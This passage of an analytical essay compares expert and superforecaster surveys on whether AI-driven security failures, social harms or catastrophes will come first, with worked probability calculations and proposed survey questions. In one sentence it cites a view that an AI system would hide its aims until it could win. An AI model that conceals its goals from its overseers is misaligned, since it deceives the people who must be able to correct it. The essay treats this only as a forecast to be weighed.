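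Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, may have contributed to far worse harm. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concludes that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred against the Rohingya before and during the killings in Myanmar, though nobody knows how many of the killings would have happened with a different feed. The evidence of broader political damage is mixed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent less time on the sites, but their political views were no less polarised. Three months may be too short to undo the effects of years, so the experiment doesn't rule out long-term harm from the algorithms.

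All these cases came years before the security incidents of 2025 and 2026, but criminals had also used AI before then. In 2019 fraudsters cloned an executive's voice and tricked a British energy firm into sending them about €220,000. Which class of harm came first depends on how large a harm must be to count and which kinds of AI are included, and there may be earlier cases of both.

| What counts | Security failure | Social harm | Which came first |
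|---|---|---|---|
| Any documented harm from AI | 2019: voice-cloning fraud | From 2013: Dutch benefits model | Social harm |
| Harm that helps to bring down a national government | None | 2021: Dutch government resigns | Social harm |
| Harm from AI released since ChatGPT | By September 2025: espionage campaign, and smaller frauds before it | From about 2024, if AI held back hiring | Disputed |
| Attacks costing $10 billion a year, or a 5% fall in employment that a statistics office attributes to AI | No agreed count | Not yet | Undecided |

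People who expect security failures first usually have recent, general-purpose models in mind. That restriction is reasonable, but it has to be stated because it excludes the earlier social harms by definition. Without it, the claim that security failures come first is false at the two lower thresholds in the table. The order at the highest threshold is still unsettled.

The Dutch case also weakens one of the arguments for the usual order. Mass unemployment requires thousands of employers to adopt AI, but a single public agency can change how it treats hundreds of thousands of people at once, and it doesn't need a capable model to do so. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian scheme called Robodebt automatically demanded over A$1.7 billion that more than 400,000 welfare recipients did not owe. It calculated their incomes by dividing a yearly total evenly across the fortnights.

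## What experts and forecasters expect

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so any claim about where one would fall in the sequence is a forecast. Researchers have collected forecasts from hundreds of experts, but nearly always about one harm at a time. These forecasts give fairly firm support to the conclusion that the first large AI disaster will probably fall far short of a global catastrophe, but they don't show whether smaller disasters would come before a catastrophe.

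### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The experts rated only risks in their own fields. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in cyberattacks and weapons, 125 in misalignment (AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's) and 66 in inequality and unemployment.

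For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, and again assuming that they would take cost-effective measures.

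Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With safeguards, it stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Between 11% and about 19% | 11% |

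The researchers list the four risks whose probability fell most with safeguards, by 8 to 10 points. Inequality and unemployment is not among them, so its probability without safeguards was likely no higher than 19%. The experts may think ordinary safeguards help less with unemployment than with weapons, but the researchers note that a higher probability can also fall further.

These experts may be more worried than most people who know the subject, because they specialise in AI risk, some volunteered, and each rated the dangers they work on. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers: "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

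### Why the percentages don't give an order

All the figures share one deadline. An expert who gives weapons 21% and misalignment 17% by 2030 hasn't said which would come first. Suppose the two kinds of catastrophe happened independently and at constant rates. The rates would be −ln(1 − 0.21) / 5, or about 0.047 a year, for weapons and −ln(1 − 0.17) / 5, or about 0.037, for misalignment. The chance that the weapons catastrophe came first would then be

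0.047 / (0.047 + 0.037) ≈ 56%.

With safeguards, the same calculation gives 58%. Even on these generous assumptions, the figures favour one order only slightly.

The researchers also didn't ask how likely the catastrophes were to happen together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If the 18 always happened together, the chance would be 10%. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers warn against combining the figures into one total because the categories overlap.

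The five levels of harm also do not show whether small disasters come before large ones. An expert who gives 50 points to "substantial" harm and 20 to "catastrophic" harm thinks the lesser outcome is more likely, but could still believe that any catastrophe would come without warning.

The financial threshold is the biggest problem. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in this study, though most people would call it a security failure. A recession that followed mass automation could count too, so some of the probability for "inequality and unemployment" may reflect social disruption rather than mass death. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths equal over $10 trillion, a hundred times the study's financial threshold. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds may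 not be equivalent. They raised the financial one from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some of the harms exceed that amount every year.

### Disasters of two sizes

Forecasts for two sizes of disaster are more informative about order. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the panel's May and June survey.

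The smaller disaster was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If the disaster does happen, the experts thought it had a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives overall chances of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

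The larger disaster was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate probabilities for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| AI progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe of that size would also kill at least 50 people, so AI can't pass the larger threshold before the smaller one. But the first event to pass the smaller threshold could itself be a catastrophe. Out of 100 possible futures, 62 contain a disaster that kills at least 50 people by 2050, and with rapid progress 5 contain a catastrophe. Even if no smaller disaster preceded any of the five catastrophes, the first disaster would be a smaller one in 57 of the 62 futures, or 92%. With slow progress the share is 98%.

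This result is fairly robust, since the share would still be 84% if the true chance of catastrophe by 2050 were 10%, twice the experts' figure. The calculation is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly and the 62% figure isn't conditional on any particular speed of AI progress.

The forecasts give much less information about the futures in which a catastrophe happens. An earlier disaster might occur in all five of them or in none. If the timing of the disaster and the catastrophe were independent, we could estimate the number from the panel's dates. The table below gives estimates for rapid progress, with the catastrophe risk spread evenly within each period.

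| When the catastrophe happens | Share of catastrophes by 2050 | Chance that a smaller disaster came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2030 | 20% | 8% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 23% |
| 2036–2050 | 60% | 46% |

The weighted average is about 34%, so only about one catastrophe in three would follow a smaller disaster. The true figure is probably higher, because AI that could kill a tenth of humanity would probably cause smaller accidents too. But some of the panel's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before deaths reached 10% of humanity. If they are right, a smaller disaster would often prevent the catastrophe, and a larger share of the catastrophes that still happened would be sudden. The percentages are therefore compatible with both Carlini's view that harms arrive in turn and Hubinger's view that an AI system would hide its aims until it could win.

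### Other orders the forecasts imply

The panel's experts expect governments to act before a disaster forces them to. They gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030, and a 16% chance of a smaller disaster by 2031. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

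The experts also expect cybercrime to grow well before democracies collapse. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $50 billion in 2028 and $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, or $35 billion and $46 billion if it is slow. Even with rapid progress, the experts gave only about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. This is only weak evidence that security failures come before social disruption, because much cybercrime doesn't involve AI and the fall of two large democracies is far more severe than a doubling of cybercrime losses.

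Biosecurity experts expect human-caused epidemics to be rare. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. At 1.5% a year, the cumulative chance of such an epidemic would reach 50% after 46 years. The chance of the panel's smaller disaster would reach 50% in about 2044. The two surveys suggest that a deadly accident or costly cyberattack will come before an AI-assisted epidemic, though different people answered them and the epidemic's threshold is 2,000 times higher.

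It is harder to tell whether experts expect a disaster or mass unemployment first. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel forecast when AI would outdo a highly skilled professional at nearly all office tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if that happened, a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050. Together these imply a 40% chance by 2050, compared with 62% for the smaller disaster, so the experts seem to expect a disaster before AI can do almost any office job. But mass unemployment could come earlier, from weaker AI, or much later, if employers are slow to adopt AI that is capable enough.

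### Forecasters who expected slower AI

These dates depend on how well the forecasters judge AI progress, and their record is poor. In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to Hadshar. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the Delphi figures. Much of the gap may come from the tournament's higher threshold for a catastrophe, which was 800 million deaths rather than one million. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, a 17% chance of a million deaths would become a 0.02% chance of 800 million.

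Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to several AI advances that have since happened, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. The superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, were therefore more surprised by these advances. The averages leave out advances that didn't happen, so they don't measure whether the experts were too confident about some of those. They also don't settle who was right about catastrophe, since accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about existential risk.

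A more recent forecast also looks too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026 the panel's experts expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

If forecasters underestimate AI progress, they will predict harms too late. The error will be larger for cyberattacks and loss of control than for mass unemployment, because employers would still need time to reorganise. Correcting it would strengthen the case that cyberattacks come before mass unemployment and weaken the case that catastrophe comes last.

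### How wording changes the answer

Forecasting websites let anyone submit a probability for a public question and watch the forecasts change. Metaculus, one of the largest, has a question on whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The Delphi researchers cite its forecast as broadly consistent with their own results, to within a factor of ten. But the ratio of deaths to financial losses in the Metaculus thresholds is very different from the ratio in the Delphi study.

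| Forecast | Deaths | Losses | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" harm | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Metaculus question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Expert panel, smaller disaster | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

AI could reach the Delphi study's threshold most easily through financial loss, and the expert panel's through deaths. A $100 billion cyberattack without casualties would be a catastrophe in the Delphi study but the smaller disaster in the expert panel's survey, so taking one event from each can't establish an order. A website's probabilities for a large incident and for mass unemployment by the same date would share the Delphi study's problem of not showing which is likely to come first. If each had a 40% chance by 2035, either could still be almost certain to come first.

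Even the answer to a single survey question can be misinterpreted. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute presented one figure as the probability that experts gave to rapid AI progress. The blogger titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the question had actually asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, should have answered 20%, despite giving rapid progress a probability of zero. The institute corrected the wording, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

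Some surveys of AI harms don't cover when the harms would occur. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that, depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers they surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. More than half also thought that misinformation and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. A researcher could hold both views and expect those harms in any order.

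### Questions that would reveal an expected order

Survey designers could ask respondents directly about the order in which they expect AI harms to arrive. Each question would count deaths as caused by AI if an independent inquiry found that they would not have happened without AI.

1. If AI causes more than a million deaths within twelve months before 2051, what is the probability that an AI incident at least a year earlier had killed between 50 and 100,000 people?
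2. Suppose that by the end of 2030 AI can match the best human experts at most office work. What is the probability that AI causes more than a million deaths between 2031 and 2040 if an AI incident has already killed at least 1,000 people, and what is it if none has?
3. If AI causes more than a million deaths before 2051, what is the probability that the employment rate of Americans aged 25 to 54 had already averaged at least five percentage points below its 2025 level for a full year?

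The first question covers the chance that a smaller disaster would come before a catastrophe if one happened, which the panel's figures leave out. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, an answer of 90% means a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe with no smaller disaster before it, while an answer of 20% means a 4% chance. The one-year gap gives people time to respond to the warning, and the upper limit keeps the early deaths in a catastrophe from being counted as a separate incident.

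The second is about what an early disaster would do. Forecasters who expect people to learn from it should give a lower probability of catastrophe after an incident than without one, and those who expect it to weaken society should give a higher one. But a forecaster might also give a higher probability because the incident revealed that developers were careless, which would make a catastrophe more likely whether or not the incident happened. Specifying AI's ability in advance removes one common cause of incidents and catastrophe, but not all of them.

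The third distinguishes Hammond's expectation of economic upheaval before superintelligence from the fear that a small group could cause a pandemic while most people still have jobs. It doesn't require a statistics office to decide how many jobs AI destroyed, but this means an ordinary recession could count as upheaval.

Nobody could score forecasts on the first or third question unless a catastrophe happened. A version about smaller disasters might give an answer sooner: if an AI incident kills at least 1,000 people before 2036, what is the probability that an earlier one killed between 50 and 999? Forecasters who did well on such questions would deserve more trust on questions about a million deaths, provided the larger disaster came about in a similar way.
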